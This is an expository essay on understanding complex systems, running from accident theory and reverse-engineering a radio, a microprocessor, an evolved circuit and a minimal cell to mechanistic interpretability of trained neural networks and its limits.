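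Perrow added that no organisation could manage both properties well, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add more interactions. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the design of the system, not that they are frequent. He recommended giving up nuclear power but tolerating and improving chemical plants and air travel.

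A Berkeley group that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found that a carrier's crew combines central command with improvisation. In routine work, orders come down through the ranks. When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant expertise, and even a junior sailor can halt a landing. The crews also train constantly, check one another's work and encourage people to report their own mistakes.

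In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both views with the record of US nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but he found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. The alarm at a base in Wisconsin was wired wrongly, so pilots there heard the signal to take off in fighters with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway.

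Both theories are difficult to test against accident records. Perrow's theory allows for long periods without an accident, and a defender of the Berkeley view can always say that an organisation that had an accident was not really a high-reliability organisation. The two sides may also have studied different kinds of system. Nancy Leveson and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart.

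Perrow's two properties are more useful for deciding where to add slack or barriers than for proving that an accident is inevitable. The January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan airport, which killed 67 people, supports this. Investigators found that a helicopter route passed as little as 75 feet below the path of aircraft approaching one of the runways, and that records already contained thousands of close encounters. The coupling was tight at that spot, but people had chosen the route and could move it.

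### Different principles for complex systems

David Krakauer (2019), in *Emergent Engineering*, asks why people can reach the Moon but have had far less success with cancer, financial stability and online security. He attributes this to applying classical engineering to systems that violate nearly all its assumptions, and he proposes different aims for engineering such systems. The table condenses his lists.

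| Classical engineering | Complex systems | Krakauer's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Use principles that hold for the parts and the whole | Few general principles, and new properties in the whole | Change the incentives or selection pressures on the parts |
| Use nearly faultless parts | Parts fail often, and results come from averaging | Accept faulty parts and average out their errors |
| Remove uncertainty and minimise failure | Much uncertainty, and parts with many possible behaviours | Aim for a good spread of outcomes, not a single best one |
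| Stay where responses are linear | Often close to thresholds | Control non-linear behaviour and influence tipping points |
| Prevent the parts from adapting | Parts constantly learn and adapt | Make use of their adaptation |

The contrast in the middle rows is too sharp, because engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Gunter Stein notes that even the best electronic equipment fails about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, which is why the X-29 had three digital control channels and three analogue ones in reserve. Krakauer himself lists non-linear control theory among the fields that already work the way he recommends. The first and last rows contain his more distinctive idea. A bacterium, a trader or a hacker may change behaviour in response to a redesigned controller, whereas a wing does not.

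One of Krakauer's examples is the vaccine, which protects people almost entirely by prompting the immune system to respond and adapt to the pathogen. He says that such success depends on a deep understanding of complex systems, but Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, when nobody knew what a virus or an antibody was. Krakauer also advises giving up ideals such as complete cures and total security. That is reasonable for influenza, which changes so fast that manufacturers update the vaccine every year, but vaccination eradicated smallpox.

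He also cites neuroprosthetics, electrical implants that restore lost movement or perception. Their designers do not have to work out the brain's code in full, because the brain learns to use the implant. His third example, the auction, works through incentives. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value a licence at 100, 80 and 60. Each does best to bid what the licence is worth to her, so the first wins and pays 80. The seller does not need to estimate the licence's value or model the bidders' businesses.

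But such rules can also go wrong. New Zealand used second-price auctions to sell radio spectrum in 1990 and set no minimum price. One company bid 100,000 New Zealand dollars but paid only six, because the second-highest bid was six dollars. This result was consistent with the theory, which guarantees that the sale is efficient but not that the price is high.

The science writer John Horgan doubts that general principles of complexity will help engineers much. In Scientific American's *Can Engineers and Scientists Ever Master "Complexity"?*, he recalls that cybernetics, catastrophe theory and chaos theory each raised great hopes that faded as its limits became clear. He adds that people may change their behaviour when they learn what scientists think of them, so modelling a society can change it. He still grants that engineers have managed extraordinarily complex systems for energy, transport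 and food.

Designers can allow for some of these reactions by testing a rule on people before relying on it. When the US government began auctioning radio licences in 1994, it chose a design in which bidders could see one another's offers and respond over many rounds. Economists had first tested the design on volunteers in a laboratory.

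## Reverse engineering a radio, a microprocessor, an evolved circuit and a minimal cell

Biologists have to work out how a cell or a brain functions without any design documents. It is hard to tell whether they have succeeded, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can, however, test their methods on a machine that people already understand. If the methods fail on the machine, researchers have reason to doubt what the same methods seem to show about a brain.

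The test is not conclusive, since a stethoscope is useless for examining a computer chip but good for examining a heart. Still, a researcher who keeps using a method that failed on a machine should be able to explain what about living things makes it work on them.

### The biologist and the radio

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, proposed a test of this kind for cell biology. He studied apoptosis, the process by which a cell destroys itself. About 10,000 papers on it appeared every year, yet the more facts biologists learned, the less they seemed to understand. He suspected a fault in their approach, so he imagined applying it to a broken transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

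His biologists buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that the radio falls silent without a certain wire, which leads to a long, extendable metal object, and names the object the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds a different object that seems just as important. Some radios need the first object and others the second, and after a long dispute somebody discovers a switch that determines which one a radio uses. All of these results are correct. The biologists end up with a catalogue of all the parts, their connections and the effects of removing them, and they can repair a radio by replacing a part that has visibly burnt out.

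They will probably fail if the parts are intact but out of tune. A simple calculation shows why. A radio selects a station with a coil and a capacitor, which together respond most strongly at the frequency

f = 1 / (2π√(LC)),

where L is the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance of the capacitor. With 200 microhenries and 127 picofarads, f is about 1,000 kilohertz. If the capacitance drifts upwards by 10 per cent, f falls to about 950 kilohertz, and the radio picks up a different station or none. The capacitor looks the same as before and has the same connections, so the catalogue is no help. A repairer who knows the formula can measure the frequency and adjust the capacitor.

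Lazebnik attributed the engineer's advantage to language. Biologists' diagrams use arrows to show which molecule affects which, but usually don't show by how much. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives a value for each component, so an engineer can calculate what the circuit will do and recognise familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. Some biologists objected that cells are too complex to describe this way, but Lazebnik answered that an approach that is inefficient on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. Others objected that biologists knew too little to describe cells formally, but he thought a formal description would help them learn what to measure, since biochemists had discovered enzymes by noticing that measured reaction rates differed from calculated ones.

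But the engineer has other advantages besides language. She knows what a radio is for and how people usually design one, and she has a diagram of the particular design. Lazebnik says his own radio was still broken partly because he had lost its diagram.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead to the kind of account of a microprocessor that computing students learn. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, an Atari games console. In the students' account, such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and activates the circuits that carry it out, such as an adder that sums two numbers held in small stores called registers.

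A group called Visual6502 had already worked out the chip's wiring. It dissolved the casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon in 72 images and traced the connections with software and by hand. The group identified 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, and inferred another 1,018 of a second type that it could not photograph. Its simulation of the chip calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it runs the original games. Unlike any neuroscientist studying a human brain, Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete wiring diagram, a complete record of activity and the freedom to alter any part.

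Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the microprocessor. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so they recorded ten seconds of each as it started up. Then they disabled the 3,510 transistors one at a time, by fixing each one "on", and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
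|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

These published counts add up to 3,511, one too many, but the error does not affect the argument. Some of the 186 transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that Donkey Kong happened to require when it started. A researcher who reasoned as neuroscientists often do about brain damage might wrongly say that these transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong. The games differ in the program that the processor reads from memory, so nobody could have found a game in the processor's transistors.

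Neuroscientists also look for neurons that are "tuned" to something, such as a line at a particular angle. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest point on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they show have no direct role in producing it. Their activity probably just varied with the stage of the game.

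The next analysis measured correlations among a sample of 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost independent, yet the group as a whole was far from independent. Researchers have found the same pattern in neurons. It can arise because weak correlations add up across many pairs. If all 64 transistors vary equally and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their total activity is 1 + 63ρ times what it would be if they were independent. A correlation of only 0.05 multiplies the variance by about four. Very different circuits can therefore produce this pattern, so finding it reveals little about what a circuit computes.

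When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over regions of the chip, as some brain recordings do, they found rhythms much like those of a brain. Neuroscientists often interpret this mixture of frequencies as a sign of self-organised criticality, the behaviour of the sandpile model, but hardly anyone would attribute that to a processor. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

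Finally, Jonas and Kording looked for a few patterns of activity that could be added together in varying amounts to approximate the activity of all 3,510 transistors. They settled on six patterns and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the processor, but they could identify them only because they already knew what the signals did. The method also assumes that the patterns add up, but transistors interact non-linearly.

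### Whether the test was fair

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from microprocessors. Neurons are noisy and have far more inputs than transistors, and brains can often compensate for damage. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only a few thousand parts, its transistors are all of one basic type, and it does exactly the same thing every time. The usual methods might work better on brains if brain regions are more specialised than regions of a general-purpose processor, because tuning would then be a better guide to function. Jonas and Kording mention this possibility but warn that the specialisation may be partly an illusion, since closer studies have found very varied responses within single regions.

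Another objection is that the experiments were badly chosen, and Jonas and Kording largely agree. A game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so its failure when a transistor is disabled reveals little about what that transistor does. They suggest that disabling transistors would be much more informative if the chip repeated a single operation.

Addition shows how this could work. The processor writes numbers in binary, with columns for ones, twos, fours and so on. Suppose an experimenter disables one transistor, and then 1 + 4 gives 1 and 2 + 2 gives 0. Both answers are too low by four, so the chip has probably lost the output of the fours column. If 1 + 4 still gives 5 but 2 + 2 gives 0, the output works and the fault is probably in carrying from the twos column to the fours. These two sums are enough to tell the faults apart, but an experimenter would be unlikely to try them without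 suspecting that the chip adds in binary. As Jonas and Kording say, a researcher who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

An engineer could also have started from the Visual6502 wiring diagram and ignored the activity. On this chip, a transistor of the second type keeps a logic gate's output wire at a high voltage unless other transistors connect it to ground. If two transistors in series make that connection, the output is low only when both are on, which makes the arrangement a NAND gate. The engineer can replace each such arrangement with a gate symbol, then look for groups of gates that form adders and registers. Each step shortens the description. Someone who knows what a gate is can understand a chip of this size from photographs in this way.

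The same approach is harder to use on a brain, because a map of the connections would not show how each neuron responds to its inputs. That missing information also matters for plans to emulate brains. Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of the chip, but the methods they tried did not lead to an explanation of it. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but would not do so with their current approaches.

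### A circuit that nobody designed

The designers of the radio and the microprocessor kept the parts separate and used them for definite purposes. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit without such a designer. He used a corner of 100 cells on a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by changing a string of settings. The circuit had to produce a steady high output for one of two tones, 1 kilohertz and 10 kilohertz, and a steady low output for the other.

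The computer began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two pitches. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by combining strings, with the better ones chosen more often, and altering a few bits at random. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best one did it without any visible fault. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and required none of Thompson's time.

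Many people had thought the task impossible for such a circuit because it had no clock and each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Thompson held cells at constant values, checked whether the circuit still worked, and found that it needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output. He suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

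The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved, but made occasional errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening. When he loaded the best string into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another 100 generations in the new position restored perfect performance.

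Researchers later explained much of how the circuit worked. They drew it as a diagram of logic gates and found three parts. While the input is high, all three settle into a fixed state and nothing further seems to happen. When the input drops, the first part begins to oscillate, in a way that depends on how long the input was high. The other two turn the differences in oscillation into a steady output within 200 nanoseconds. Some of the unconnected cells matter because they lie beside the wires between the parts and slightly alter the delays.

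They could not explain how the circuit kept track of time while it was inactive. Neither a computer simulation of the gates nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. They guessed that electric charge slowly built up or leaked away somewhere in the silicon, but could not confirm it. Their partial account still gave some assurance that the circuit would not develop a fault that builds up over months of use, because it returns to the same logic state whenever the input is high.

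The evolved circuit was hard to understand because its diagram left out something that mattered, not because of its size, which was only 32 cells. Chip designers follow strict rules so that a transistor's only important property is whether it is on or off, which is why the 6502's wiring diagram is enough to simulate it. Thompson's selection process had no such rules and rewarded any physical effect that improved the score. Biologists face the same problem, because natural selection is not constrained by designers' rules either, so they cannot assume in advance which physical details of a cell they can ignore.

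### A cell with unexplained genes

Building a minimal bacterium tests how much people need to understand about an evolved system before they can rebuild it. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt to strip *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterial parasite of cattle and goats, down to the genes it needs for growth in a rich laboratory medium. The first design, based mainly on existing knowledge of molecular biology, did not produce a living cell.

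They had more success with a method much like the one Lazebnik's biologists used on the radio. They inserted short pieces of DNA at random places in the genome, where they disrupt whatever gene they hit, and recorded which cells survived. Improved versions of the method revealed genes whose loss slows growth without killing the cell at once, and these had to stay. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) explains why disrupting single genes is not enough. If two genes do the same essential job, the cell can survive losing either one but dies if it loses both. The team building the cell therefore had to build reduced genomes and test them. After several rounds they had a synthetic genome of 473 genes, about half the original number, and transplanted it into a cell of a related species. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, grew and divided.

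Nobody knew exactly what 149 of the 473 genes did. Biologists could describe 84 of them only in general terms, such as the class of chemical reaction involved, and the functions of the other 65 or so were completely unknown (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides, encodes an assortment*). The researchers could still build the cell because they copied working genes and only had to choose which ones to keep. Inventing a gene for a new purpose would have required much more knowledge. Even choosing is difficult. Most projects to design a genome still rely on trial and error, according to *Mesoplasma florum*, a 2024 review of a similar bacterium.

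Researchers also repaired the cell without fully understanding it. JCVI-syn3.0 often grew into long filaments and took two to three hours to double in number, compared with one hour for the cell it came from. According to Breuer and colleagues, restoring 19 genes produced regular spherical cells that doubled in about two hours. Some of these genes have a known role in cell division, but the functions of others were unknown. A biologist could therefore pass Lazebnik's test of fixing a radio without being able to fully explain how the radio works.

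For the repaired cell, JCVI-syn3A, Breuer and colleagues built the kind of quantitative description Lazebnik had asked for. Their model includes 338 reactions involving the products of 155 genes, only about a third of the cell's total. It requires the cell to produce each substance as fast as it uses it up, and a computer then finds the reaction rates that give the fastest growth. To predict the effect of losing a gene, the researchers delete its reactions and calculate whether the cell can still grow. In their experiments, disrupting any gene predicted to be essential either killed the cells or put them at a disadvantage.

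Other biologists have tried to reduce the number of unexplained genes by asking what any cell must be able to do. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) looked for missing functions as an engineer would. Such work drew attention to tasks that biologists had at first overlooked, such as disposing of damaged proteins and the harmful by-products of failed reactions. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life’s Mechanism*, a 2022 review, reports that computer methods had suggested functions for 66 of the 149 genes.

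In 2026 Mushegian and colleagues examined 56 genes that still had no predicted function. They compared the proteins these genes encode, including their predicted shapes, with better-known proteins and proposed functions for about a quarter of them, which would leave roughly 40 genes without a prediction. One proposal supports Lazebnik's argument that a formal description shows biologists where to look. The map of the cell's reactions included the processing of certain sugars, but nobody had identified the protein that brings them into the cell. One of the unexplained genes encodes a protein that resembles known sugar transporters and may bring these sugars in, although it might carry components of DNA and RNA instead.

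These predictions are based on resemblance, and experiments have yet to confirm most of them. Resemblance can be misleading because old parts often evolve new functions. One protein looks like a bacterial toxin but has lost a component that such toxins need to work. The cell cannot live without this protein, so it presumably does something else.

### Obstacles other than size

The microprocessor has the most parts of the four systems, but people understand it best, because its designers built it in layers and engineers have concepts for each layer. Thompson's circuit has only 32 cells and is one of the hardest to explain, so the number of parts is not the main obstacle. The neuroscientists' methods failed on the microprocessor mainly because the experiments engaged too many functions at once and nobody used the methods to look for an adder. Lazebnik's biologists could not explain a radio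 with a hundred parts because they lacked the concept of tuning.

A lack of modules is a more plausible obstacle in the two evolved systems, but it does not explain all of the difficulty there either. Thompson's circuit had three distinguishable parts, and the puzzling part was a physical effect within the first. Biologists can separate the minimal cell's genes and disrupt them one by one, but they often do not know what function to look for. They made progress on some genes by thinking of a task that a cell needs to perform.

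People designed the radio and the microprocessor, so these two systems are weak evidence that natural systems will also divide into intelligible layers. The evolved circuit and the cell are better evidence, and investigators have found some of the organisation in both without a plan to guide them. Neither case establishes that the remaining gaps are permanent. A brain may be harder to understand than any of these systems because the obstacles can occur together. A researcher may have to find out which physical details matter, where one part ends and another begins, and what the parts do, without being able to control the brain's activity as precisely as an engineer controls a chip.

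## Explaining what a trained neural network computes

Researchers can inspect and alter every part of a trained neural network, as Jonas and Kording could with the microprocessor. But training does not keep a network's parts separate the way a chip designer does, so a complete list of the weights explains very little.

### Why single neurons mislead

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early work on image classifiers linked single neurons to visual attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge". In larger networks, the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. AI Frontiers describes a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which researchers searched for the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly. They found a compelling pattern, but it disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences.

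The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons. Suppose a network with two units has to represent three features: a cat, a bridge and French text. It can give each feature a pair of values, one for each unit, as in the table. A later unit calculates how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each unit's current value by the feature's value for that unit and adding the results.

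| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for cat | Reading for bridge | Reading for French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bridge | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| French text | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

A threshold at zero removes the negative readings and leaves only the right feature. But someone who looks only at unit 1 cannot tell a bridge from French text, because its value is −0.5 for both. The arrangement works best if the features rarely occur together. When a cat and a bridge are both present, the units' values add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature's reading is only 0.5.

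A layer with thousands of units has room for a vast number of patterns that barely interfere with each other. Two random patterns across 1,000 units typically overlap by about 0.03, where identical patterns overlap by 1. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons, without knowing in advance which ones the network uses.

Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside a network and for what that pattern represents. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and what it represents the content. Finding a vehicle does not establish its content, because a pattern that appears whenever there is a cat in the picture may represent cats or anything shaped like a cat.

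### From recorded activity to a tested explanation

Researchers commonly work in four steps:

1. They choose a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and record the network's internal values on many examples.
2. They look for features. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the recorded values x as a sum of patterns, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Each d is a pattern and each f is its strength. The autoencoder has many thousands of patterns but may use only a few at a time. Researchers guess what a pattern stands for from the examples in which it is strongest.
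3. They trace which features influence which, and so arrive at a circuit, a small part of the network that they think produces the behaviour.
4. They intervene. They may remove a feature (ablation), replace its value with the one it has on a different input (patching), or strengthen it (steering), and they check whether the output changes as their account predicts.

Interventions are necessary because a feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it, just as the activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the screen without producing it.

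Williams and colleagues hold that this research aims at a mechanistic explanation, which should support intervention because it identifies what to change to alter the network's behaviour. They reject a sharp division between studying a network's mechanism and studying its behaviour. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways, so testing a network on well-chosen unusual cases can rule out some explanations before anyone examines its internals.

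### A network that adds by turning angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) explains nearly everything that one small network does. The network is a transformer, the kind used in language models, but it has only one layer, 512 neurons and just over 200,000 weights. It adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so its answer for 100 and 50 is 37. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer the rest almost perfectly.

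Addition of this kind works like a clock face with 113 positions, on which adding a number means turning the hand further. The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, and b by those of wb. It then combines them with two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

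Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

One value of k is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network adds up the scores from five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers call its key frequencies. The table shows the result of counting all five equally, which is roughly what the real network does.

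| Distance of c from the right answer | Score with k = 14 alone | Sum over all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer gets more than 2.59, so the right one wins easily.

Nobody had told the network about sines and cosines, so the researchers needed evidence that it works this way. They first noticed that its internal values rise and fall periodically as the inputs increase. A formula using only the five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss (the average error) fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005. Much of the remaining 5 per cent apparently did not help with the task.

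They also tested individual parts of the network. They replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each built from the sines and cosines of one frequency. The loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any key frequency from the scores made the network much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the neuron activity outside the ten patterns for the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that rates all 113 answers as equally likely.

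The explanation also accounted for the network's grokking, the delayed jump in its accuracy on new pairs after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network's answers depended on the five frequencies throughout training. This dependence grew steadily from about pass 1,400, long before accuracy on new pairs improved. Accuracy rose when the network lost the answers it had memorised. But these measurements require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and the researchers could not predict when the jump would come.

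The analysis of this network successfully describes it with a handful of internal variables instead of 200,000 weights, which is the kind of coarse-graining that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. But it took a great deal of manual work, even though the rule for the task was already known. Nanda and colleagues expected larger models to have more and bigger circuits, and thought researchers would have to automate the analysis.

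### What researchers can explain in large models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a way to automate much of the tracing. The method replaces the model's neuron layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to approximate what those layers do using features that are easier to interpret. For a single prompt, a program then calculates how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that may have led to a particular word.

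Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used the method in 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step and had not just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, although the graph also contained a weaker direct link.

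Researchers asked a language model to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its final digit, 5, by adding 6 and 9 modulo 10. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. People therefore cannot rely on a model's own account of how it calculates.

The graphs leave a lot out. According to a set of notes on the method, Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on only 50 per cent of prompts. The tracing software, *circuit-tracer*, adds "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so a graph can match the model's output while an important step is hidden in the error. The first graphs also didn't explain why the model directs its attention where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025)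 added explanations of that part a few months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Lindsey and colleagues said that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they saw only a fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also says that the graphs "partially" reveal the model's steps.

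Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. In late 2025 they reported training small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while leaving enough to do the task. The remaining circuits were about a sixteenth of the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

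In one task the model has to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. The researchers found that such circuits still did their tasks when every other unit was fixed at its average value, and that the network failed without the circuits' units.

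These explanations are more complete than the attribution graphs, but they cover much simpler behaviour. Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and they could not yet keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. The best commercial models are far larger, so for now the method is a way to study small networks. The researchers had only preliminary results from using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one.

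Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used their Jacobian lens to identify concepts that a large model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each output changes when each internal value changes slightly. The researchers average these effects over many contexts, so the lens identifies what an internal state tends to make the model output later, not just its next word (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

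They call the set of states they found the J-space. They compare it with the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small part of the brain's information that is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while most processing is automatic. The J-space reportedly has all five properties they expect of a workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. They questioned the Anthropic team over several rounds, and the team kept revising its report, partly in response. This is a more demanding check than reading a finished paper, but it is not an independent repetition of the experiments.

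Apolo, an AI company, estimates that the J-space accounts for only a few per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity. The lens therefore leaves most of the activity undescribed, including any process that affects an answer without ever being close to words. It may still explain a larger share of the model's behaviour, because a small part of the activity can have a large influence on what the model writes. Because the network is non-linear, a slope is accurate only for small changes, and researchers have to run the model to find out what a large change does. The lens could help an investigator to see what a model is considering, but it is much less suited to showing that nothing else is happening in the model.

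### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

More than one circuit may pass every test. Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports their finding that several circuits usually reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit allowed several interpretations.

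Suppose, for example, that a network must output yes when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. One group of neurons computes "A or B, but not both", another computes "A without B, or B without A", and the output is yes if either group is active. Each group gives the correct result for all four combinations of inputs, so the network still works if an experimenter removes either one. An investigator who finds only the first group has found a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, like one of two genes that do the same essential job in the minimal cell.

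Researchers can resolve this by continuing to look, because the full explanation is that the network contains both groups. Multiple interpretations of one circuit are harder to deal with. For example, a neuron that is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high means "true". If low means "true", the same neuron computes "or", because its output is true whenever either input is true. Both descriptions fit every measurement of the neuron. Researchers can often choose between them by checking what the neuron's inputs respond to and what its output leads to, but a neuron deep inside a network may have no clear link to either.

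Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have one true decomposition into parts. They think researchers should choose the decomposition that best helps them predict and intervene for the purpose at hand. A single feature in one autoencoder can split into several narrower features in an autoencoder of a different size, and many researchers treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the real features. But biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules without asking which description is correct.

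This reply works when two descriptions predict the same result for every intervention, but not when methods give conflicting results about the same network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that two ways of removing neurons, setting them to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs, gave completely different results about which neurons mattered. This could happen if a neuron's output stays close to 5 on every input. Later neurons may depend on that constant, so setting it to zero could do great damage. Replacing it with its value on another input would change almost nothing, because the neuron carries almost no information about the input. Both experiments are valid, but a researcher has to say whether she is asking if the network depends on the neuron's output or if it uses information the neuron carries about the input.

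The circuits that researchers find can also depend too much on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a test in which rephrasing the prompts changed the circuit that a standard method found. It proposes a method that guarantees the circuit stays the same under limited changes to the set of examples.

Two networks can do the same task in different ways. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can do modular addition without the trigonometric identities. This is a reason to look inside each network, since its behaviour alone doesn't reveal its method.

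Non-uniqueness threatens control and assurance more than it threatens understanding. A developer who finds and removes a circuit for a dangerous behaviour may leave a second circuit that produces the same behaviour.

### Searches that would take too long

Even if a network contains a small circuit for a behaviour, finding it may take too long. Suppose the circuit consists of ten of the 512 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network. There are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten neurons from 512, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need almost 10,000 years to try them all.

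Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, for many kinds of circuit, no search method is likely to avoid most of these tests in every case. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks made of plain layers of neurons, which are also components of transformers. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and accepting a circuit that is only approximately the smallest does not help in general.

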